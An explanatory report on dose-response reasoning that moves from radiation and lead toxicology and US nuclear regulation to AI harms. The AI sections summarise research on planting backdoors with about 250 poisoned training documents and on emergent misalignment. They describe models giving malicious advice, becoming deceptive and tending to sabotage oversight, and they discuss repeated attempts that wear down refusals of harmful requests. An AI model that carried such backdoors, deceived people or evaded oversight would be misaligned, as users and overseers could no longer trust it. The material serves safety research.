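The background argument also holds only if the new exposure acts through the same process as the existing one. If a chemical damages the liver in a way that nothing else does, the relevant slope is the one at zero dose, where the curve may be flat. Rhomberg and colleagues think the necessary conditions rarely hold for effects other than cancer. One of them worked for Dow Chemical and several for consultancies, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. They agree with the National Research Council's committee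 that linearity at the very lowest doses does not justify drawing a straight line from the experimental data down to those doses.

### Atomic-bomb survivors and nuclear workers

For radiation, the main human evidence comes from the Life Span Study, which follows survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Ozasa and colleagues (2012) analysed deaths among 86,611 survivors, and their best estimate of the threshold dose for solid cancers was zero. The lowest dose range with a statistically significant increase in risk was 0 to 200 mGy. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations many countries follow, considers the survivors' risk proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, chance and small biases increasingly obscure any effect.

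The survivors received their dose almost instantly, whereas a nuclear worker receives small amounts over many years, which may give cells time to repair the damage. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports on INWORKS, a study of this gradual exposure in 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States who had worn radiation badges. By the end of the study, 103,553 of them had died, 28,089 from solid cancers. The rate of death from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray.

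Few workers received anything close to a gray. The average total dose was about 20 mGy, and the estimated increase at that dose is 1%. If the workers who died of solid cancer had also received 20 mGy on average, radiation would account for about 290 of the 28,089 deaths.

Richardson and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the lower doses alone:

| Total doses included | Increase in the rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
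|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Up to 400 mGy | 63% | 34% to 92% |
| Up to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| Up to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Up to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| Up to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

These results make a threshold of 100 mGy hard to defend, since there is a measurable increase even in the 0–50 mGy range. They don't rule out a threshold of 10 mGy, and below 20 mGy the data are compatible with considerable harm, no effect or a benefit. The estimates also suggest that the curve is steeper at low doses, but the evidence for this is weaker because the rows are not independent (each range includes the ones below it) and two formal tests for curvature gave p-values of 0.11 and 0.08.

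If workers with higher doses also smoked slightly more, smoking could produce an effect of about 1%. Richardson and colleagues had no direct data on smoking, so they checked indirectly. Leaving out lung cancer reduced the estimate only from 52% to 46% per gray. Deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low-dose radiation is not known to cause, rose by 12% per gray, with an interval from −43% to 68%. This result gives no sign that smoking biased the estimate, but the interval is too wide to rule that out.

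Earlier studies of workers show how fragile such estimates can be. One with 407,391 workers in 15 countries found an increase of 97% per sievert (for gamma rays, one sievert corresponds to one gray). The result lost its statistical significance when researchers removed the Canadian workers, whose dose records were uncertain, according to *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea*. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) found an increase of 28% per sievert for all cancers except leukaemia among 167,003 workers in the United Kingdom. That is about half the INWORKS figure, though the confidence intervals overlap. INWORKS also used data from the same British registry, so the two results don't independently confirm each other.

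### Lead

The evidence of a supralinear curve is stronger for lead. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) combined data on 1,333 children from seven studies. As the lead in a child's blood rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, IQ fell by about 4 points. It fell by about 2 more points between 10 and 20 micrograms and by about 1 more between 20 and 30. IQ therefore fell by about half a point per microgram in the lowest range and a tenth of a point per microgram in the highest.

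Assuming a straight line would have been reckless in this case. A regulator who knew only the highest range and extended its slope downwards would have predicted a loss of less than one point between 2.4 and 10 micrograms, about a fifth of the observed loss.

Lanphear and colleagues could not assign children to different levels of lead, so their estimate depends on how well they adjusted for differences between families, such as the mother's IQ and the home environment. The curve they fitted describes only the range of blood lead they observed. It uses the logarithm of blood lead, so the IQ it predicts would rise without limit as lead approached zero. The slope below the observed range remains uncertain.

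### The case for thresholds and hormesis

Some thresholds are uncontroversial. The liver turns part of every dose of paracetamol into a toxic substance, which it neutralises with glutathione. A normal dose leaves plenty of glutathione, but an overdose uses it up, and the toxic substance then destroys liver cells. It would therefore make no sense to add up a thousand people's normal doses and compare the total with a fatal overdose. Rhomberg and colleagues argue that bodies generally compensate for small disturbances and fail only when a disturbance exceeds their capacity to compensate.

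Radiation damage also has a threshold when it comes from many cells dying at once, as in skin burns. Defenders of a threshold for cancer argue that normal metabolism damages DNA constantly and cells repair most of it, so they may also be able to handle a little radiation spread over years. In 2005, the French Academy of Sciences doubted that the linear model could validly estimate cancer risk below 100 millisieverts (mSv), and doubted it even more below 10 mSv.

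A threshold of this kind would have to apply to the rate at which people receive radiation. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year, so most people would reach a lifetime threshold of 100 mSv by middle age, and every later dose would add to their risk.

The main objection to a threshold for radiation-induced cancer is that, at very low doses, lowering the dose further reduces the number of cells hit without weakening each hit. Most cells at these doses receive no radiation track. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore concluded in a 2012 paper that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective in that range or if a single track could do no damage. That condition is demanding but not impossible to meet.

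Rhomberg and colleagues also argue that errors in measuring dose can make data look linear even when there is a threshold. Suppose the true threshold is 10, and researchers estimate a dose of 5 for a group of people who actually received between 1 and 20. Some of them exceeded the threshold and fell ill, so the group appears to have been harmed by a dose of 5. In INWORKS, however, the estimated slope roughly doubled when the analysis included only workers from later years, when measurements were more accurate. Better measurement did not make the effect disappear, although it might still reveal a threshold at a lower dose.

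Hormesis also has some biological support. The NRC acknowledges that cells probably adapt to low doses, and a cell that responds to a little damage by repairing more than it needs to could end up healthier. The evidence from human populations is less convincing. Some studies found less cancer in places with more natural radiation, but *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* notes that these places are usually at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. One report found that cancer deaths were below the national average in Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for radioactive radon gas, but another report six years later found no difference between residents whose houses had high and low radon levels.

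A study needs as many people to detect a benefit as to detect a harm of the same size. The difficulty of studying low doses, which defenders of hormesis often cite against the linear model, therefore applies equally to their own claim that low doses are beneficial.

### The linear model in American regulation

Evidence could refute the scientific claim that risk is proportional to dose even at 1 mGy, but assuming it may be a sensible policy for regulators even if it turns out to be false. When the NRC adopted the linear model in 1991, it stated that effects at very low doses were "not firmly established". It chose the model "as a policy matter" because nobody had convincing evidence of a threshold or fully understood the effects of low doses.

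The model also supported a rule requiring nuclear plants, hospitals and others to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits. If every dose carries some risk, any dose is worth reducing if doing so is cheap enough. In 2015, petitioners asked the NRC to drop both the model and ALARA, partly on the grounds that low doses are beneficial, an effect called hormesis. They also asked it to raise the limit for the public to 100 mSv a year, a hundred times the present limit. The agency refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis.

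In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". In its proposed rule, published on 15 July 2026, the NRC kept the model, calling it "the most appropriate available consensus model", but proposed to abolish ALARA.

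The agency considered treating any dose below a fixed limit as safe, as it does for skin burns, but concluded that the evidence does not support this for cancer. Some accepted thresholds have also become less certain. Experts used to think cataracts had a well-defined threshold, but newer research suggests that they may develop at lower doses or have no threshold at all.

The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", which would require more protective measures as doses pass a series of set levels. The agency calls these levels thresholds, but they are cut-offs, since it does not claim that doses below them are harmless. It argues that under ALARA nobody knew when a dose was low enough, so companies spent large sums on tiny reductions. WXXI News reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a 55 mph speed limit with an added rule to drive as slowly as reasonably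 achievable. The agency estimates that the whole proposed rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year.

The general dose limits would stay at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public. But workers could exceed the annual limit if their total over several years stayed low enough, and companies could apply for higher public limits case by case. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agrees with the agency about the science but objects that the rule would expose people to more radiation to save the industry money (The Daily Record, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026). The industry's trade association told WTOP News that it would continue to reduce doses and would not let them rise to the limits (*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, 2026).

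A regulator can consistently keep the linear model and drop ALARA, because it can accept that a risk exists and still decide that reducing it further costs too much. But the agency also maintains that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, which is harder to reconcile with the model. Someone who received the public limit of 1 mSv every year for 70 years would accumulate 70 mSv. At the INWORKS rate, this would raise a 20% risk of dying from solid cancer to about 20.7%. A worker at the occupational limit would accumulate 100 mSv in two years. Few people receive such doses, possibly in part because of ALARA.

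The NRC describes the linear model as conservative, meaning it is more likely to overestimate the risk than underestimate it. That would be true if the real curve had a threshold or became shallower at low doses. If the curve is steeper there, as it seems to be for lead and may be for radiation, a straight line drawn from high doses underestimates the risk. Assessors therefore need some evidence that the curve is not steeper at low doses before they treat a linear default as cautious.

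The public comment period ended on 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect in early 2027. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA. However, proof of a threshold would not necessarily justify looser limits. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of what a worker may legally receive in a year.

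## Whether AI harms have a dose and a threshold

Some causes of AI harm come in amounts, although AI has no instrument for measuring a dose, as a scale does for chemicals or a badge does for radiation. A developer may train a model on a few bad examples or thousands, a person may chat with it for five minutes a day or five hours, and an attacker may send a forbidden request once or a thousand times. Showing that the smaller amount is harmless requires choosing a response, such as the share of malicious answers, and measuring it at several doses, which few studies have done.

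### Poisoned documents

Language models learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web, where anyone can plant a document. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor was mild and made the model write gibberish.

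The poisoning attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Toxicologists usually state doses per kilogram of body weight because a larger body dilutes a chemical. Stating the dose of bad text as a percentage of the training data makes sense only if more data dilutes it in the same way, which did not happen here. If a developer treated 0.001% of bad text as too little to matter, the 600-million-parameter model could receive about 70 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. The 13-billion-parameter model could receive about 1,550, six times the number that worked. Any fixed percentage allows more documents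 as the training data grow, so a limit that protects a small model may not protect a large one. Souly and colleagues note that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out the dilution.

The apparent threshold between 100 and 250 documents may reflect how the researchers defined success. They counted a backdoor as successful only if a measure of how garbled the text was rose by more than 50 points, roughly where people would notice, so a smaller effect at 100 documents would have counted as a failure. The number of documents needed may also differ for more complicated behaviours or larger models, and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers carry out afterwards.

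The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

### Emergent misalignment by share of bad data

Bad training data can also do harm without a trigger phrase. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect at OpenAI in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked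 for quick ways to make money.

They then mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. When 5% of the examples were bad, the model gave no malicious answers in their evaluation. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% (1,500 bad examples) for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% (4,500) for insecure code, where it was still mild. Because the total never changed, we cannot tell from this experiment whether the share or the number of bad examples matters. The poisoning study separated the two.

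The score of 0% at the lower share resembles a toxicologist's no-observed-adverse-effect level. The evaluation had 44 questions and a strict grader. By the rule of three, finding no malicious answers in 44 is compatible with a rate of almost 7% on similar questions.

Wang and colleagues also broke the model's internal activity down into features, one of which is most active on text by or about morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, so the feature is probably part of the cause of misalignment. Its activity had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model did not yet appear misaligned.

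Another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, also scored 0% on the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature was more active in that model too, and in other tests the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. These results suggest that the evaluation has a detection limit, and that the absence of malicious answers at 5% is not evidence of a threshold. A threshold could still exist, because a feature can become slightly more active without changing any answers. The researchers say that 25% is not a lower bound, because earlier studies had altered models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

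The apparent threshold also depends on how researchers define and measure the response. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) reports that most studies use a small set of questions, and that the rates they report vary with the questions, the judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Raising that cutoff could move the apparent threshold from 25% to 50% without any change in the model. When Domingues and colleagues tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, they found that models with similar overall rates misbehaved in very different ways.

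Models can be judged misaligned even after training on data with no malicious content, which should count as a dose of zero. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, reports results for models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. The judge that scored their answers rated 5.9% of coherent answers as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. An earlier study of deliberately insecure code had found 4.0%. If the judge is reliable, the amount of malicious content is the wrong measure of dose, because something else about narrow training can cause the same effect. But if the judge is wrong about one answer in twenty, studies that report rates of around 5% may have measured little more than its errors.

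The harm from a dataset may depend on how long a model is trained on it as well as on its content, so a dataset that is harmless in a short training run may be harmful in a longer one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 publicly available models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

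The same study proposes a threshold in model size, because the two affected models both had more than 200 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. So the size at which the effect appears must depend on the training data or the test, and a developer cannot assume that a small model will be unaffected.

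Adding harmless data is not a reliable remedy either. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed unrelated chat conversations into training data containing bad financial, medical and sports advice. The mixing slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but did not eliminate it, and the subject of the bad advice affected misalignment much more.

### Time spent with a chatbot

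For people, the obvious dose is time. In 2025, MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which describes a 28-day trial with the same design, reports that participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked.

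The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so this apparent dose-response curve does not show that heavier use caused the harm. If lonely people chat for 40 minutes a day and everyone else for 10, the heaviest users will be the loneliest even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. To find out whether heavier use causes harm, researchers would have to assign different amounts of it, for example 10, 30 and 60 minutes a day.

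In the trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned exposure, though at only two levels. They paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also met more people in person, and some reported asking friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the effect does not seem to require an emotional relationship with the chatbot.

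This is better evidence that AI use can cause loneliness, but the effect is small and the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group.

The trial provides little evidence that the dose is daily minutes of use. If each extra minute did harm, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no such relationship. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Harm might therefore build up over months, or early adopters might differ in other ways, since the trial did not randomise account age. Every participant used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial can't show whether lighter use is harmful.

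Other recent trials compared types of chatbot, or a chatbot with something else, and their results point in different directions:

- Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier.
- Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that people became less satisfied with their real social lives after three weeks with a chatbot that constantly affirmed their views.
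- In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), users of a wellbeing app had more positive feelings after six weeks than a control group, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* describes a small experiment in which friendly chats with AI made people feel no more dependent on it than keeping a journal did.

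### Five doses of friendliness

The experiment closest to a toxicologist's varied how eagerly a chatbot sought a relationship and kept conversation time roughly constant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to create five versions. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it was unaltered, and at +1 it was very warm and claimed to have feelings and experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation.

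The effects were strongest at a middle dose, +0.5, where people found the chatbot most engaging, became most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future. All three were lower at +1, perhaps because the extreme version made people uneasy. A regulator who tested only 0 and +1 and drew a straight line between them would have underestimated attachment at +0.5. Making the most extreme chatbot half as friendly would have made people more attached to it. This matters because the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3 on this scale.

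Attachment is not necessarily harmful. After four weeks, the friendly versions had no measurable effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones, and the confidence interval ruled out an average effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. But a few people can be harmed even when the average barely changes. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who felt sadder each week about parting from the chatbot even though they liked it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependence. The friendly versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people. Between people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version and people who discussed politics with a cold one, the difference was one extra case for every 11.

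A single conversation had no significant effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later, whereas four weeks of conversations with the friendly versions raised it by 5.8 points out of 100. These results could mean that one conversation is below a threshold, but they also fit an effect proportional to the number of conversations. In that case, one conversation out of 21 would raise the wish by only 0.3 points, which is too little for a study of this size to detect.

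### Repeated attempts

Probability theory gives much of the dose-response curve when the dose is the number of attempts. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. The task could be a maths problem or a harmful request, in which case an attempt succeeds when the model complies, and the developer counts that as a failure.

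Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined a puzzle about this formula. Earlier studies had averaged over many problems and found that failure falls much more slowly, as a power law proportional to k^(−b). The explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. Compare two sets of problems, both with an average success rate of 50% on one attempt. In one set every problem has p = 50%, and in the other p is spread evenly between 0 and 100%:

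| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if every p is 50% | Unsolved if p varies evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.1% |

In the varied set, the easy problems are soon solved, leaving those with a very small p. The chance that any one of these stays unsolved still falls exponentially with more attempts, but so slowly that these problems dominate the average. The average in the last column is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved.

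Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. If problems are spread evenly near p = 0, b is 1. With b = 0.3, so many problems are hard, with p near 0, that halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts.

They tested the explanation on 128 maths problems and on 159 harmful requests that had been put repeatedly to well-known models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The average across problems or requests usually fell as a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attacks succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts. The average fell faster than any power law because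 there were no very resistant requests to slow it.

The same idea makes forecasting more efficient. Instead of fitting a curve to the averages, a tester can estimate the distribution of p and use it to calculate the effect of further attempts. On artificial data where the true value of b was known, this reduced the relative error in b by about a factor of ten.

The linear no-threshold model follows from the mathematics for only one kind of dose, the number of attempts. If each of k attempts has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, and kp is small, the chance of at least one harmful answer is almost exactly kp, so ten attempts carry about ten times the risk of one. There is no threshold unless p is exactly zero. Averaged over requests, the curve flattens as attempts increase, because the most vulnerable requests produce harmful answers early and later attempts add less. In the varied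 set, the attacker succeeds with 50% of requests after one attempt and 99% after a hundred. A straight line drawn from zero to the result at a hundred attempts would predict only 1% after one attempt. Using heavy attacks to estimate the risk from casual ones in this way could therefore greatly understate it.

### Limits of the toxicology analogy

AI exposure has no common unit like the gray, which measures absorbed radiation energy in the same way whether the source is a hospital scanner or a nuclear reactor. Hours of use are a poor substitute, because an hour with a wellbeing app is very different from an hour with a flattering chatbot. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes treating AI exposure as having several dimensions and changing over time. Kirk and colleagues built a partial substitute for a common unit by having another AI model rate 100 chatbots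 on how much they sought a relationship. Zero on their scale is one model's normal behaviour rather than an absence of exposure, so a threshold above zero would mean little for any other chatbot. The response to exposure has no agreed unit either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that some studies measure AI dependence with scales adapted from smartphone or internet addiction, while others use their own questionnaires, some of which may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance.

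Many arguments for thresholds in toxicology depend on the body repairing itself between exposures. A model's parameters stay the same until someone trains it again, so it does not repair itself, but further training can undo some damage. After GPT-4o had learned to give malicious answers from 6,000 examples of insecure code, Wang and colleagues almost eliminated those answers by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully disappeared by the end of the experiment. In the poisoning study, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, even though adding more clean text to the original mixture had made little difference. Clean data may therefore help more when a model is trained on it after the bad data than when the two are mixed.

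It is unclear how robust this recovery is. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that most of the apparent rapid recovery vanished after controlling for answer length. A developer who relied on a quick repair might have mainly changed the model's style.

The evidence on recovery in people is indirect. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the 14-day group was still less lonely two weeks after the restrictions ended. These participants also said they were using AI less than the control group, although the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference. The trial therefore cannot show how long the effect of a given exposure lasts after the exposure stops.

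Toxicologists can also combine decades of data because the substance stays the same, whereas chatbots change. Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots released between 2023 and 2025 became more relationship-seeking by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. A number of minutes found to be safe with a 2023 model might not be safe with a 2025 one. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* suggests using these changes as natural experiments. If a company updates its chatbot overnight, researchers can compare users just before and after the update without assigning anyone to a group.

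People also adapt to AI, as they do to many drugs. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants found the friendly versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, and the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth. Over the same month, however, they became sadder about parting from the chatbot. Researchers who measured only enjoyment would have concluded that its influence was fading.

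The dose analogy is weakest when the response changes the dose. In a feeding study, the experimenter decides how much the rats eat, but people decide for themselves how long to chat. Four weeks with a friendly chatbot made people want more AI companionship, so a low dose may not stay low. An attacker whose first attempt fails can also rewrite the request, which may raise the chance that each attempt succeeds (p) as well as the number of attempts (k). If it does, a straight line that assumes independent attempts would underestimate the risk.

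## Small harms spread over many people

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that many people at low risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) was Down's syndrome, which affected 0.7 per 1,000 babies born to mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 born to mothers aged 40 to 44. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies and 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome. Mothers of 40 and over had 1% of all babies and 13% of the cases.

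The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. Suppose that it has a million users, of whom 1% are especially vulnerable:

| Users | Number | Chance of harm in a year | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 |

A safeguard that protected every vulnerable user completely would prevent 100 of the 1,090 cases. A safeguard that cut everyone's risk by a fifth would prevent 218, although a typical user would have only a 1-in-5,000 chance of benefiting. Rose called this the prevention paradox, in which a measure that does a lot of good for a population offers little to each person in it.

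The pattern is common in medicine, but not universal. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* found it in the risk factors for heart disease, stroke and several other major diseases. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, followed a group of people for 29 years and found that most dementia cases came from those at normal risk. However, *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that focusing on the high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases arise there. If the vulnerable users in the table had a 20% chance of harm, they would account for 2,000 of the 2,990 cases. A developer therefore needs to know the size of each group as well as its risk.

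Measures that apply to everyone can also do harm. Rose cites a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 a year. If the general safeguard in the example harmed one user in 4,000, perhaps by blocking an urgent medical question, it would harm 250 people while protecting 218.

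Harm that affects everyone is also hard to notice. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. If a chatbot flatters all its users equally, comparing them with one another may show who is most susceptible to flattery, but not how much harm the flattery does. To measure that harm, researchers need to compare the users with people who use a different chatbot or none.

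### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for one kind of subtle harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. An AI model rated how far each conversation had the potential to cause any of these, from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives the rates of severe potential in its summary of the study:

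| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

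The rating had two stages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a "severe" rating as agreement even if the human rated the conversation moderate. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, such errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe ratings in that category. The first stage also wrongly removed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations, which would push the rates down. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

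The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about society and culture and about healthcare and wellness. For software development, the most common topic, the rate was below 1%. (Anthropic's summary has slightly higher figures for the first three, at 9.5%, 6.2% and 5.6%.)

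Rose's point applies here too. In Anthropic's figures, the rate was only 1.2% in business and finance, but those conversations made up 26% of the total, so they contributed about three of these cases per 1,000 conversations overall. The rate was eight times as high in relationships and lifestyle, but those conversations made up less than 8% of the total, so they contributed fewer than eight per 1,000. A developer who monitored only relationship conversations would miss many of the cases.

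All these rates measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about their own health, so the doctor could disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write every message to a difficult relative may still end up saying exactly what they mean.

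The team also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted values. These figures may be too low, because the team saw each conversation in isolation and few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. But the team did not confirm the cases with the users or establish what those users would have believed or done without Claude.

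Sharma and colleagues calculate that out of 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. This estimate is a good reason to investigate, but it would be wrong to report it as 76,000 people harmed, because it counts conversations in which harm could occur.

The trend analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics cannot explain all of the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued gradually over several months. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users may send fewer complaints about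 them, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the sample.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users who showed signs of regret were less positive, but those who had apparently adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. A developer who relied on complaints to find this kind of harm would therefore miss much of it, and one who trained a model to earn approval might make it worse.

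### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. In *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, The Decoder applies these shares to about 800 million weekly users, which gives 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

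Neither number shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms occur in every society, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have had these symptoms without it.

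OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week doesn't rule out a large effect from ChatGPT either. The estimate would be the same whether ChatGPT had raised the share from 0.14%, adding 80,000 people a week, or lowered it from 0.16%, helping 80,000.

The estimates are also an uncertain count of people in distress. OpenAI says its system must accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly affect the results.

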